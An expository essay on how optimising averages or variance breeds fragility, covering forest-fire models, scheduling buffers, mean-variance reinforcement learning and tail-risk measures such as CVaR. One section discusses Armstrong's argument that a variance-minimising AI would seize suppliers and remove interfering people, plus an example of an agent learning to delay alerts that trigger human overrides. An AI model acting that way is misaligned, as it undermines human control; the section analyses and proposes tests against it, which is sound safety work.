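A designer with limited resources tends to protect against the most likely shocks. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study how this affects the damage from less likely ones. Their model is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and sparks fall mostly in one corner. The optimiser plants trees one at a time, choosing the site that gives the highest expected yield (the average density of trees left after a spark). It reaches yields above 0.9 by leaving lines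 of empty sites as firebreaks. Most of the firebreaks are in the corner where sparks are common, and the rest of the forest grows in large unbroken patches.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of this model. Let p be the density of sparks at a place and s the area of the patch around it. The expected area burnt grows with p·s, while the firebreak needed per unit of area is proportional to 1/√s, the ratio of a patch's perimeter to its area. The combined loss from fires and firebreaks is lowest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 100 times larger.

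Now suppose one half of a forest receives 1,000 sparks for every one that lands in the other half. The table compares three designs with the same total length of firebreak. It shows the average share of the forest burnt by one spark, first with the expected pattern and then after an unforeseen change, such as a new road, makes sparks equally likely everywhere.

| Design | Expected pattern | Even pattern | Largest fire |
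|---|---|---|---|
| Least average burn | 0.11% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Least average squared burn | 0.13% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The first design does three times as well as equal patches when the forecast holds, but 15 times as badly when the forecast fails. The second design's largest fire is a fifth the size of the first's, though its average burn is about 20% higher. In this model, maximising the average yield causes the extreme fragility, and penalising squared losses reduces it.

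Newman and colleagues obtained a similar result by making the forester averse to large losses. On a 128 × 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate aversion and to 0.888 with strong aversion, while the largest fires became much rarer. They also expected such designs to cope better with changed spark patterns and gaps in firebreaks, because the largest patches are smaller. A single tree planted in a firebreak creates such a gap and joins two patches into one. Carlson and Doyle mention the usual engineering remedy of accepting less than the peak yield and using the difference for extra protection.

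The model is a useful warning but weak evidence about real disasters. Carlson and Doyle stress that it does not realistically represent any specific system. Their simulations and the exact solution also give different rates at which the probability of a large fire falls with its size. According to Newman and colleagues, this probability falls as the size to the power −3/2 in the exact solution, but to the power of about −1/2 in measurements of real forest fires. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general version of *Highly optimised tolerance* obtains a power law only by assuming three other power laws. The pattern of protection against planned shocks and sensitivity to others is easier to recognise. For example, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that the internet copes well with changes in traffic but is highly sensitive to bugs in network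 software.

Spare capacity can also disappear a little at a time. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, describes a model of delays in which a task cannot start until earlier tasks finish, and a time buffer B absorbs part of any delay. In the simplest case, each train in a chain waits for one other:

new delay = max(previous delay − B, 0) + fresh delay.

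Suppose fresh delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 minute. With a buffer of 2 minutes, a train inherits 0.26 minutes of delay on average. Cutting the buffer to 1.5 minutes raises this to only 0.72 minutes, which may look like a small increase in return for running more trains. With a buffer of 1.1 minutes, the average inherited delay is 4.7 minutes, and at 1 minute or less it grows without limit. The critical buffer is larger when a train waits for several others. Bouchaud argues that competition encourages operators to keep cutting slack until a breakdown, after which regulators restore some of it.

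An operator can find the critical buffer in a simulation before cutting the actual buffer, and should repeat the simulation with newly drawn delays 20% longer than usual. A 1.1-minute buffer would fail that test. Keeping a larger buffer reduces the variance of delays but also reduces capacity or speed. In the forest, protecting the reserve lowers the average yield. Neither remedy makes ordinary results more variable, so a designer who minimises only variance has no reason to remove the buffer or the reserve. The pressure to remove them comes from the wish for higher output.

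### What small disturbances were doing

Managers of lakes, fisheries and pastures also want steady results. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) modelled a lake polluted by nutrients, a harvested wild population and a grazed rangeland, and found that trying to reduce variance over two to four years can drive an ecosystem into a degraded state. A model of human foragers in *Should I stay or should I go?* shows a similar trade-off between reducing variance and staying within safe limits.

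One reason is that management can hide the signs of declining resilience. In a standard equation for a system that returns to equilibrium at rate κ after random shocks of constant intensity, variance is proportional to 1/κ, so it rises tenfold as κ falls from 1 to 0.1. If a manager adds corrections that raise the recovery rate to κ + 5, variance is proportional to 1/(κ + 5), and the same fall in κ raises it by only 18%, which is easy to overlook. If the manager then becomes unable to intervene, the system recovers ten times more slowly than it would have without management before κ fell.

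The manager can measure κ by suspending the corrections for a short time in a small area and timing the recovery from a minor disturbance. In a healthy system with κ = 1, variance during this test is six times its managed level, so the test is suitable only where that much variation is safe. If κ is already close to zero, suspending the corrections could cause the failure.

Another reason, according to Carpenter and colleagues, is that controlling variance removes pressures that may build tolerance of stress. Preventing small disturbances can also let fuel build up, as in fire suppression. Suppose vegetation adds one unit of fuel a year, a fire burns all the fuel present, and the damage grows with the square of the fuel. If fires break out in 10% of years, the average damage is 19 units a year. If firefighters stop nine out of ten of them, the average rises to 199, because fires are ten times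 rarer but burn ten times as much fuel on average. Yet under suppression, any given decade has a 90% chance of having no fire, in which case its record will show no damage and no variance.

Real fuel decays, so it does not build up for ever, and the effect varies with the vegetation. The evidence is strongest for dry pine forests in the western United States, where frequent mild fires once kept the undergrowth thin. The effect is disputed in chaparral, the shrubland of California. In 1983 Richard Minnich compared satellite images of southern California and Baja California in Mexico, where fire control was much weaker. He concluded that suppression in chaparral had reduced the number of fires but not the area burnt, so individual fires had become larger. Jon Keeley and colleagues responded in 1999 with state records going back to 1910, which showed no increase in fire size. They also found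 that large fires did not depend on old vegetation, which would mean that clearing fuel does little to prevent them.

Where fuel does accumulate, the remedy is to burn some of it deliberately. In the example above, a planned burn every ten years causes 100 units of damage each time, or 10 a year on average. The standard deviation of yearly damage is then 30, compared with 0 in a quiet decade under suppression. Planned burns avoid the much larger fires, but an agency judged on a few years of results may be unwilling to accept the added variation.

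Engineers can plan small failures in a similar way. *Resilient Control* (Chamon, Amice and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that relaxes its requirements when a disruption makes them too costly or impossible to meet, as when a heating system lets the bedrooms cool to keep the pipes from freezing. The designer assigns a penalty to each violation. The controller then relaxes a requirement until the benefit of relaxing it further equals the added penalty, weighted by the probability of the disruption. It therefore allows larger violations in rarer emergencies. It may also violate requirements during mild disturbances when it could have met them, which makes ordinary operation less steady. Requirements that protect life should stay fixed.

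### Does stabilisation explain heavy tails in general?

*Embrace the chaos* (Hinterthuer, 2015) quotes Carpenter as saying, "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." The models above support this only for systems with a threshold or a feedback loop that makes collapse possible, because every model includes one.

Bouchaud is sympathetic to the broader idea. He argues in his review that pursuing efficiency often drives systems towards a *critical point*, where small shocks can spread through the whole system, and that efficiency and resilience may be incompatible. Some of the evidence comes from a common model of markets, in which past volatility raises future volatility by a feedback factor g, and the average squared volatility is 1/(1 − g) times what it would be without feedback. Estimates of g are typically 0.8 or more, which means feedback multiplies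 average squared volatility at least fivefold. Most large price jumps also have no obvious cause in the news. But Bouchaud concedes that there are "many more narratives than hard empirical evidence" for criticality as the explanation, and that it is often unclear why a system would move towards the critical point.

Heavy tails have several other possible causes. The outside shocks may be large, even if economists cannot identify them. A few firms may be so big that their individual troubles affect the whole economy. Some researchers similarly attribute market jumps to the orders of very large investors. Bouchaud replies that these investors split their orders into small pieces and that big price moves coincide with a sudden shortage of offers to trade. An economy can also fluctuate chaotically without being near a critical point. Near a critical point, fluctuations should stay correlated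 over long periods, but this test is not decisive in markets because daily, weekly and quarterly routines can also produce long correlations.

Bouchaud recommends adding a resilience penalty to whatever operators and regulators optimise, so that a solution scores worse if small changes in its assumptions would upset it. He accepts that this would raise costs. Whether the extra cost is justified depends on whether tighter control makes the tail worse in that system. A designer with a good simulator can test this by running it with tight and with loose control under the same disturbances, for long enough to include rare ones, while letting the estimates, borrowing, spare capacity and accumulated fuel respond as they would in practice. If tight control produces larger extreme losses, repeating the runs with one of these quantities held constant at a time shows which is responsible. A thermostat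 with fixed settings in a well-maintained building has none of these responses, so a long calm period there is no reason to think that risk is building up.

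## Checking a learned policy trained for consistent returns

A reviewer can read a thermostat's two settings and work out what it will do. A policy learned by trial and error is usually a large table or a neural network, so the reviewer has to rely on the training objective and on tests of behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, the learning program, or *agent*, observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. This repeats until the episode ends. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, often with later rewards counted slightly less. Training normally raises the average return. To make returns consistent as well, many researchers subtract a penalty of c for each unit of variance.

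### Which variance does the penalty measure?

The penalty can apply to the return of a whole episode or to the reward at each step, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze where each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10. If an agent always takes ten ordinary steps and then reaches the goal, its return is always zero and has no variance, but its step rewards have a variance of 10. If the goal gives 20 instead, the variance of the step rewards rises to 36.4, although the return is still the same in every episode.

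Step variance can also understate the variance of the return. Suppose each of 100 steps gains or loses 1 with equal probability, which gives a step variance of 1. If the steps are independent, the return has a variance of 100. If every later step repeats the first, the return is either 100 or −100, and its variance is 10,000. Step variance puts an upper limit on return variance, but when each reward counts 1% less than the one before, that limit is 10,000 times the step variance.

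### Refusing a free reward

Suppose luck gives an agent a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent can then take another guaranteed 10. If it always takes the second reward, its return is 10 or 20, with a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. If it refuses after good luck, its return is always 10. When the agent is scored on its mean return minus c times the variance, always taking the reward scores 15 − 25c and refusing after good luck scores 10, so the agent refuses when c is above 0.2. Refusing lowers its return by 10 in half of all episodes and doesn't raise it in the rest. If the agent could take part of the second reward, the best amount to take after good luck would be 1/c, up to the full 10, so it would leave some behind when c is above 0.1.

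A proof in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses a smaller version of this example. An agent can accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1, followed by an optional reward of 1, but its total return must have zero variance. If the agent can see its running total, it can accept the gamble, take the optional reward only when the gamble pays 0, and always earn 1. If it can't see the total, it has to decline the gamble and earns nothing. An auditor should therefore check whether the policy's inputs reveal past rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses to keep the variance small.

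Once the good luck has happened, refusing is no longer the best choice even by the agent's own score. Its return will be 20 if it takes the reward and 10 if it refuses, with no variance in either case. This is *time inconsistency*, where a plan that is best at the start stops being best later. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes three responses:

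- make a new plan at every step, without foreseeing that it will change;
- commit to the original plan;
- choose a plan that the decision-maker will still be willing to follow later.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) treats the last option as a game between the current self and all future selves. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when such plans exist and how to compute them. In the example with c = 0.3, the committed plan scores 10 at the start, while the other two responses lead the agent to take the reward every time, for a score of 7.5. Yet the committed plan never earns more than they do. A committed solution suits the decision-maker only at the initial time, as *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) notes.

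A network whose weights stay fixed after training acts like a committed plan. If a system instead re-plans while it runs, its returns may vary more than predicted under the original plan, because it isn't committed to that plan.

Commitment can also make an agent take more risk after losses. Suppose it can bet any amount on a game where it is equally likely to win 1.2 times the stake or lose the stake. For a committed plan with mean final wealth m, the score is a quadratic function of final wealth that peaks at k = m + 1/(2c). The best stake is then 0.082 × (k − w), where w is the agent's current wealth. If k is 150, the agent stakes 4.1 when its wealth is 100 and 8.2 when its wealth falls to 50. This plan has the lowest variance for its mean, but raising the stakes after losses is dangerous if the odds are worse than those in the model.

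### Why the best plan is hard to find

Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last step because the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With a variance penalty, working backwards fails because the best action after good luck depends on what would have happened after bad luck.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In their proof, half of all episodes end immediately with a return of zero. In the other half, the agent must add or subtract each number in a list. The variance is zero only if the total is always zero, as with 3 + 5 − 8. Checking whether zero variance is possible therefore means checking whether the list splits into two groups with equal sums, which can be very hard for long lists of large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, planning becomes manageable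 once the state includes the running total.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, guess the mean return and penalise the return's squared distance from that guess. They can solve this version by working backwards from the final step. They then replace the guess with the mean return of the resulting plan and repeat until the guess stops changing.

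The policy a search finds can depend on its starting guess. In the free-reward example with c = 0.15, always taking the reward scores 11.25 and refusing it after good luck scores 10. Starting the search from a guess of 15 leads to taking the reward, but starting from 10 leads to refusing it. The search can therefore produce a policy that wastes reward even when this lowers the score. In Xia and Yu's experiments, the method always found the best plan for portfolios and queues, but only locally best plans for inventory. An auditor should ask for results from several starting points.

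### What variance in training leaves out

Return variance describes only the episodes the agent has experienced, so it can leave out a rare loss, as with policy B earlier. An agent that learns to follow a narrow, predictable route also stops collecting data elsewhere. If a fault later pushes it off that route, its actions may depend on poor estimates from early in training.

A policy can have very consistent returns in familiar states while nobody knows what it would do in others. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, so more data can reduce it, whereas chance in the world, such as the result of a fair coin toss, remains however much the agent learns.

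Panda and colleagues, who ran the superconductor study described earlier, penalise the spread of the agent's return forecasts instead of the true variance of its returns. One version measures how much each forecast has moved during training. Another keeps ten copies of the forecasts, each of which skips about half the updates at random, and measures how much the copies disagree. Disagreement can show where data are scarce, but if the agent stores a separate forecast for each action in each state, neither version penalises an action it has never tried. The forecast for that action has never moved, and the ten copies agree exactly because they all start with the same values. Starting the copies with different values would be safer.

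The proof that training converges requires only that the penalty stays bounded. The penalty need not be an accurate estimate of return variance, so the final policy may not be the best one for the true mean-variance objective.

### Experiments with variance penalties

In a 2023 maze experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid a square that gave a random reward of −15, −1 or 13. The square's average reward was −1, the same as an ordinary step, and agents could avoid it by taking a slightly longer route. When the reward for reaching the goal was 20, training directly on return variance worked well. When it was 40, this method and two others that use return variance did worse, although the safe route still had no variance.

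The training updates for these methods depend on the squared return. On a safe route with ten ordinary steps, raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 raises the squared return from 100 to 900. Subtracting a running average from each return before squaring it should reduce this problem without changing the variance.

A method that penalised step variance found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40. The method replaces each reward r with r − cr² + 2cry, where y is the agent's current average reward per step. If c is 0.1 and an untrained agent averages −1, a goal reward of 20 becomes −24, a goal reward of 40 becomes −128, and the reward for an ordinary step becomes −0.9. Without discounting, wandering for the full 100 steps scores −90. Reaching the goal after ten ordinary steps scores −33 when the goal reward is 20 but −137 when it is 40, so in the second case the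 agent scores higher by avoiding the goal.

Luo and colleagues proposed replacing variance with *Gini deviation*, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns. Variance is half the average squared difference, so it is much more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. They tested both approaches on a simulated spacecraft that earned 100 for landing, plus a large random reward if it landed on the right. The variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy. The agent with a Gini penalty earned about as much as one with no penalty and landed on the left more often.

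*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) corrects a bias in the earlier training method and compares nine measures of variability. Variance and semivariance made training unstable in the maze. On the landing task, agents using Gini deviation, mean absolute deviation, the square root of semivariance, or the gap between the mean and CVaR landed on the left more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for agents using standard deviation. These tasks mostly test whether an agent can avoid noise it often meets in training, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

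Gini deviation can be worse than variance at detecting a rare loss. It is 5 for the earlier policy A and 0.2 for policy B, so B scores 25 times better, compared with 2.5 times better on variance. However, an agent with a Gini penalty of at most 1 never gains by throwing reward away, because the mean minus the Gini deviation equals the average of the lower of two independent returns. Exponential utility is another alternative, and *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) points out that a variance penalty matches it only for very slight risk aversion.

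Panda and colleagues first tested their penalty on a 12 × 12 grid with a patch of random rewards in the middle. The penalty cut return variance from about 3,000 to 500, while the average return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. For the superconductor study, they built a simulator from 58,240 production measurements, assuming Gaussian noise that grew near the limits of the heater settings and after sudden adjustments. The table gives results for the version that tracks how much forecasts change.

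| Penalty weight | Mean current (A) | Standard deviation of current late in the run (A) | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.01, which lowers the mean current by 6.3%. Whether a manufacturer should accept that depends on the product specification. If the current were Gaussian with the means and late-run standard deviations in the table, a minimum of 250 A would reject about 5% of the wire without the penalty and almost none with it. A minimum of 320 A would reject 36% without the penalty and 55% with it.

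The table also shows that reducing variability does not always improve the worst outcomes. A weight of 0.001 reduces the standard deviation of returns by a quarter but leaves the worst 10% unchanged. A weight of 1 gives the best result for the worst 10%, although the researchers consider it too high because returns vary more. This advantage is small and comes from only 40 episodes per setting, so it does not justify preferring the larger weight, but it is a reason to check tail results separately.

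### Holding a quantity at a modest target

The agents in these experiments can take only a few kinds of action. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considers a much more capable system in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. He starts with a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that optimisers often set variables to extreme values when their objective leaves those variables out. For instance, a system that maximises widget production would benefit from controlling the world's resources. A system that only has to hold production at 15 widgets seems safer, because it can make them by ordinary means.

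Armstrong gives this system the score −(v − 15)², where v is its production. As with the heating policy at the start, the expected squared error is variance plus squared bias. Ordinary production can remove the bias, but breakdowns, late deliveries and human intervention still cause variance. The system can therefore improve its score by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and, in the extreme, removing people who might interfere. Armstrong adds that other scores that peak at 15 also penalise spread.

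The algebra is correct, but the conclusion that the system would take drastic action also assumes that it can gain control with little risk of failure. Suppose production has a variance of 1, and a successful attempt at complete control would reduce that variance to zero. If the attempt fails, operators shut the system down, production drops to zero, and the squared error is 225. The attempt then improves the expected score only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 225, or about 0.44%.

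The argument also assumes that the system isn't penalised for side effects. The most it can gain by reducing variance is the variance that remains. If the standard deviation is 2, halving it improves the score by 3, halving it again adds 0.75, and a third halving adds 0.19. If each halving required an expansion of control that carried a penalty of 0.5, the system would stop after two. For a system that runs for years, the designer has to apply the penalty over the same period as the gains, or many small daily improvements could outweigh a single penalty.

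Finally, the system must keep pursuing tiny improvements. Even if any production from 13 to 17 earns full marks, the system still gains by reducing the remaining chance of leaving that range. Accepting any plan that stays in the range 99% of the time removes this incentive. But drastic plans can also meet this requirement, so the search should try ordinary plans first and stop at the first one that meets it.

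One person replying to Armstrong asks why the objective would omit anything people care about, since it could give everything at least a small weight. Another answers that nobody can yet express in mathematics or code everything people care about. Designers can still penalise known side effects and restrict what the system can do.

A further reply is that almost any goal gives a system some reason to reduce variance, because a rival with different goals might take over the world. If so, the danger isn't specific to modest targets, and changing the risk measure would not remove it. One analogy is a button that grants absolute power. Most people say they would not press it, but they might answer differently if Hitler were sitting at the same table and looking at the button.

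Armstrong's post is an argument about incentives and gives no example of a system behaving this way. A milder version could occur in ordinary automation. Suppose staff override a stock-control program on 5% of days, and each override moves stock 4 units away from its target. The overrides add 0.8 to the mean squared error, so training reinforces any available action that makes them less common, such as delaying the alerts that prompt them.

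### Tests for an auditor

An auditor with access to the training simulator can run several tests before a systematic search for rare failures:

- Give the agent unusually large early rewards and then offer it a free one. Give it early losses and then offer bets of different sizes. Compare its choices with those of an agent trained without the penalty.
- Retrain the agent with a larger fixed reward for finishing, as in the maze experiment. If it stops taking a safe route whose variance hasn't changed, the training method is probably at fault.
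- Ask whether the penalty used whole returns, step rewards or the spread of forecasts. Then fix the policy and measure the variance of whole returns in new episodes. Repeat this for several training runs, because one run may have produced a good policy by luck.
- Map how often the policy visits each state, as Panda and colleagues did, and start new episodes in the states it rarely or never visits.
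- Train with several penalty weights and report the mean, the standard deviation and the average of the worst 10% of returns. If the standard deviation falls but the worst returns do not improve, the penalty isn't reducing tail risk.
- Add free actions to the simulator that give the agent more control, such as hoarding stock, reserving a supplier's capacity or delaying manual overrides. If the agent uses them more as the penalty rises, charge for the extra stock and capacity, and make sure that the deployed system cannot delay overrides.

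## Choosing a measure of tail risk

An auditor who reports the average of the worst 10% of returns has chosen both a measure, the tail average, and a level, 10%. Either choice can reverse the ranking of two policies, as it can for policies A and B from earlier. Both break even on average, but A gains or loses 10 with equal probability, while B gains 0.2002 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 200 in the remaining case.

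### Five measures and how to read them

Let L be the loss, so that a gain is a negative loss, and let p be the fraction of outcomes that counts as the tail, such as 1%.

The *value-at-risk* (VaR) of a loss L is the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ p. When p = 1%, x is usually called the 99% VaR, and a firm loses more than x at most one time in a hundred.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) averages VaR over every tail fraction u from 0 to p:

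CVaR = (1/p) ∫₀^p VaR(u) du.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst fraction p of outcomes. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that it approaches the worst case as p shrinks towards zero and equals the mean loss over all outcomes at p = 100%.

Many papers define CVaR with a shorter formula, the mean of all losses at least as large as the VaR. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) does this safely because it first smooths the data into a continuous distribution, where the two formulas agree. They disagree for policy B, whose 99% VaR is its usual result. Every outcome is at least that large, so the short formula gives the overall mean, 0, when the correct value is 19.8. Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR is also wrong, since it gives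 200.

There are also two conventions for stating the level. Godbout and Durand give the worst fraction of outcomes, whereas Enwerem and colleagues give the fraction left over. A level of 0.95 means the worst 95% of outcomes in the first paper and the worst 5% in the second. For B, these readings give 0.01 and 3.8 respectively, so it helps to check which convention a piece of software uses.

The *entropic* or exponential measure is

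(1/θ) log E[exp(θL)], with θ > 0.

The entropic risk measure treats harm as growing exponentially with the size of the loss, at rate θ, so each additional loss of 1/θ multiplies the harm by about 2.7. Its value is the certain loss that would do as much harm as the uncertain loss does on average.

*Entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, comes from an upper limit on the probability of a large loss. For any θ > 0,

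P(L ≥ x) ≤ E[exp(θL)] / exp(θx).

Setting the right-hand side equal to p and solving for x gives x = (1/θ) log(E[exp(θL)]/p). Every θ gives a valid x, and EVaR is the lowest of these values. It is never below the CVaR for the same p. For a Gaussian loss and p = 1%, VaR, CVaR and EVaR are 2.33, 2.67 and 3.03 standard deviations above the mean.

The *worst case* is the largest possible loss, however improbable. It doesn't require choosing a confidence level, but it is infinite for a Gaussian loss, so it is useful only when the loss has an upper limit.

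### How the level changes the ranking of A and B

| Measure of loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, p = 1% | 10 | −0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 19.8 |
| CVaR, worst 2.5% | 10 | 7.8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 3.8 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.05 | 2.4 | 62.7 |
| EVaR, p = 1% | 10 | 150 |
| EVaR, p = 5% | 10 | 107 |
| Worst case | 10 | 200 |

At the 99% level, VaR is 10 for A and −0.2 (a gain) for B. B's VaR would be the same if its rare loss were 2,000 instead of 200. If the tail probability p drops below 0.1%, B's VaR jumps from −0.2 to 200.

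CVaR includes the rare loss but averages it with harmless outcomes. The loss of 200 makes up one in ten of B's worst 1% of outcomes, but only one in fifty of its worst 5%. For any p of at least 0.1%, B's CVaR is 0.2002 × (1/p − 1), which equals A's 10 when p is 1.96%. CVaR therefore favours A over the worst 1% of outcomes and B over the worst 5%. The choice of p determines what counts as a rare loss, and a loss much rarer than p has little effect on CVaR. Enwerem and colleagues describe levels from 90% upwards as risk-averse for a robot, but at 90%, which covers the worst 10% of outcomes, B's CVaR is only 1.8.

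The period matters as much as the confidence level. Suppose each policy runs once a day for 250 days, with independent results. B's daily 99% VaR would show a gain on every one of those days, but its 99% VaR for the whole year is a loss of about 350, compared with about 360 for A. B's yearly figure is this high because it has a 2.6% chance of at least two large losses over the year.

With the entropic measure, the ranking changes at θ ≈ 0.0114. At θ = 0.01, a loss of 200 has exp(2), or about 7, times the weight of no loss, which isn't enough to make up for its rarity. At θ = 0.05, it has exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight. EVaR cautiously ranks B as much riskier at both levels in the table, though its value of 107 for B is far above the mean of B's worst 5%.

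### The entropic measure and variance

For small θ, the entropic measure is close to the mean loss plus a variance penalty. Expanding the exponential gives

E[exp(θL)] ≈ 1 + θE[L] + (θ²/2)E[L²].

Since log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2, the logarithm is about θE[L] + (θ²/2)(E[L²] − E[L]²). The last bracket is the variance, so dividing by θ leaves

mean loss + (θ/2) × variance.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues derive the same approximation for returns, where a risk-averse agent has a negative parameter. The approximation is exact when the loss is Gaussian.

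The approximation is accurate only when θ times the largest loss is well below 1. For B, at θ = 0.001, it gives 0.020 and the exact value is 0.021. At θ = 0.01, the product for B is 2, and the approximation gives 0.20, less than half the exact value of 0.44. For A, the approximation is still accurate to within 1% at θ = 0.01.

A designer can use this to choose θ. Someone who would pay at most 0.50 to avoid policy A has a θ of about 0.01, and someone who would pay 2.4 has a θ of about 0.05. But a person's choice about a loss of 10 is weak evidence of how they regard a loss of 200, so the designer should show them what their θ implies for B and revise θ if they disagree.

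Heavy tails are a more serious limitation. If losses follow a power law, E[exp(θL)] is infinite for every positive θ, so the entropic measure and EVaR are infinite too. A finite value computed from a sample is then as misleading as it is for kurtosis. CVaR is finite whenever the mean loss is, and VaR always exists.

### Coherence, and a case where VaR penalises diversification

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner and three co-authors proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of risk should meet:

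- *Monotonicity*: if one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of 1 raises the risk by 1.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- *Subadditivity*: the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR, EVaR and the worst case meet all four. A mean-variance score fails the first, as the earlier lottery showed. VaR fails the last.

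Suppose a bank has 200 to lend. Each borrower defaults with probability 0.7%, in which case the bank loses everything it lent them. Otherwise it earns 5% interest. If the bank lends all 200 to one borrower, the chance of default is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is −10, a gain of 10. If it lends 100 each to two independent borrowers, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%. Diversifying therefore raises the 99% VaR to 95, which is the 100 lost on one loan less the 5 earned on the other.

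CVaR moves the other way. In the worst 1% of cases, the single loan loses 200 in 70% of them and gains 10 in the rest, for a mean loss of 137. The mean loss for the two loans is 95.5, because they rarely fail together. A manager therefore has a reason to concentrate lending under a VaR limit and to spread it under a CVaR limit.

Subadditivity also matters for supervision, because the sum of the CVaRs of a bank's trading desks is an upper limit on the CVaR of the whole bank. The sum of the desks' VaRs can be lower than the bank's VaR, unless the losses are elliptically distributed, in which case VaR is subadditive at the usual confidence levels.

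The entropic measure fails the third and fourth conditions. At θ = 0.01, doubling policy B raises it from 0.44 to 4.8, an elevenfold increase. Such a disproportionate increase is arguably right, because a firm that can survive a loss of 200 may not survive 400, and a large holding is harder to sell in a crisis than two small ones in different hands. Positive homogeneity excludes such effects, so failing it isn't necessarily a defect. The entropic measure is also exactly additive for independent losses, a convenience it shares with variance.

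### The case for VaR

A measure is *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they state its true value. Squared error does this for the mean. For the 99% VaR, a suitable rule gives a penalty of 0.99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls short. A bank can compare two VaR models by their average penalty on the same days.

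The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule for CVaR alone always gives the correct forecast the best average score. Suppose, for example, that CVaR is the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. A certain loss of 10 has a CVaR of 10, and so does a 5% chance of losing 20 with no loss otherwise. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 10 would have the best average score in both situations. If a coin toss decides which situation applies, the average score of any forecast is halfway between its averages in the two situations, so 10 would still score best. But the combined distribution has a CVaR of (0.025 × 20 + 0.075 × 10)/0.1 = 12.5.

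This objection is now much weaker. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely published workable tests for CVaR in 2014, and Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a rule can score VaR and CVaR forecasts together. A bank that has both forecasts can therefore rank its models.

VaR is still simpler to *backtest* (compare past forecasts with what happened). If a 99% VaR model is right and the days are independent, losses exceed the forecast on an average of 2.5 days out of 250, whatever the shape of their distribution. Five or more of these days occur by chance about 11% of the time, and ten or more almost never. A test of CVaR must also use the sizes of the losses, which requires assumptions about the tail. But counting days cannot show whether the losses beyond the forecast are ten times larger than the model assumes.

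VaR is also steadier than CVaR when data are scarce. In a record of 500 days, the worst 1% is five days, and the 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss. If the largest loss is 112 instead of 12, the VaR stays the same and the CVaR rises by 20. VaR's stability is an advantage if the 112 is a typing error, but a drawback if it is a real loss.

These are good reasons to use VaR to check a forecasting model, but weaker reasons to make it the target of an optimiser, because an optimiser can meet a VaR limit by moving losses beyond it, as the manager in Basak and Shapiro's model does.

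### The change in bank capital rules

Banks must hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, long based that capital on 99% VaR for banks that use their own models. In 2016 it replaced VaR with the expected shortfall (its name for CVaR) over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) traces the revision to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had too little capital to absorb their market losses. In 2012, a Basel Committee consultation criticised VaR for failing to capture tail risk. The American proposal of March 2026 gives a similar reason, that expected shortfall "better accounts for extreme losses" (quoted in National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*).

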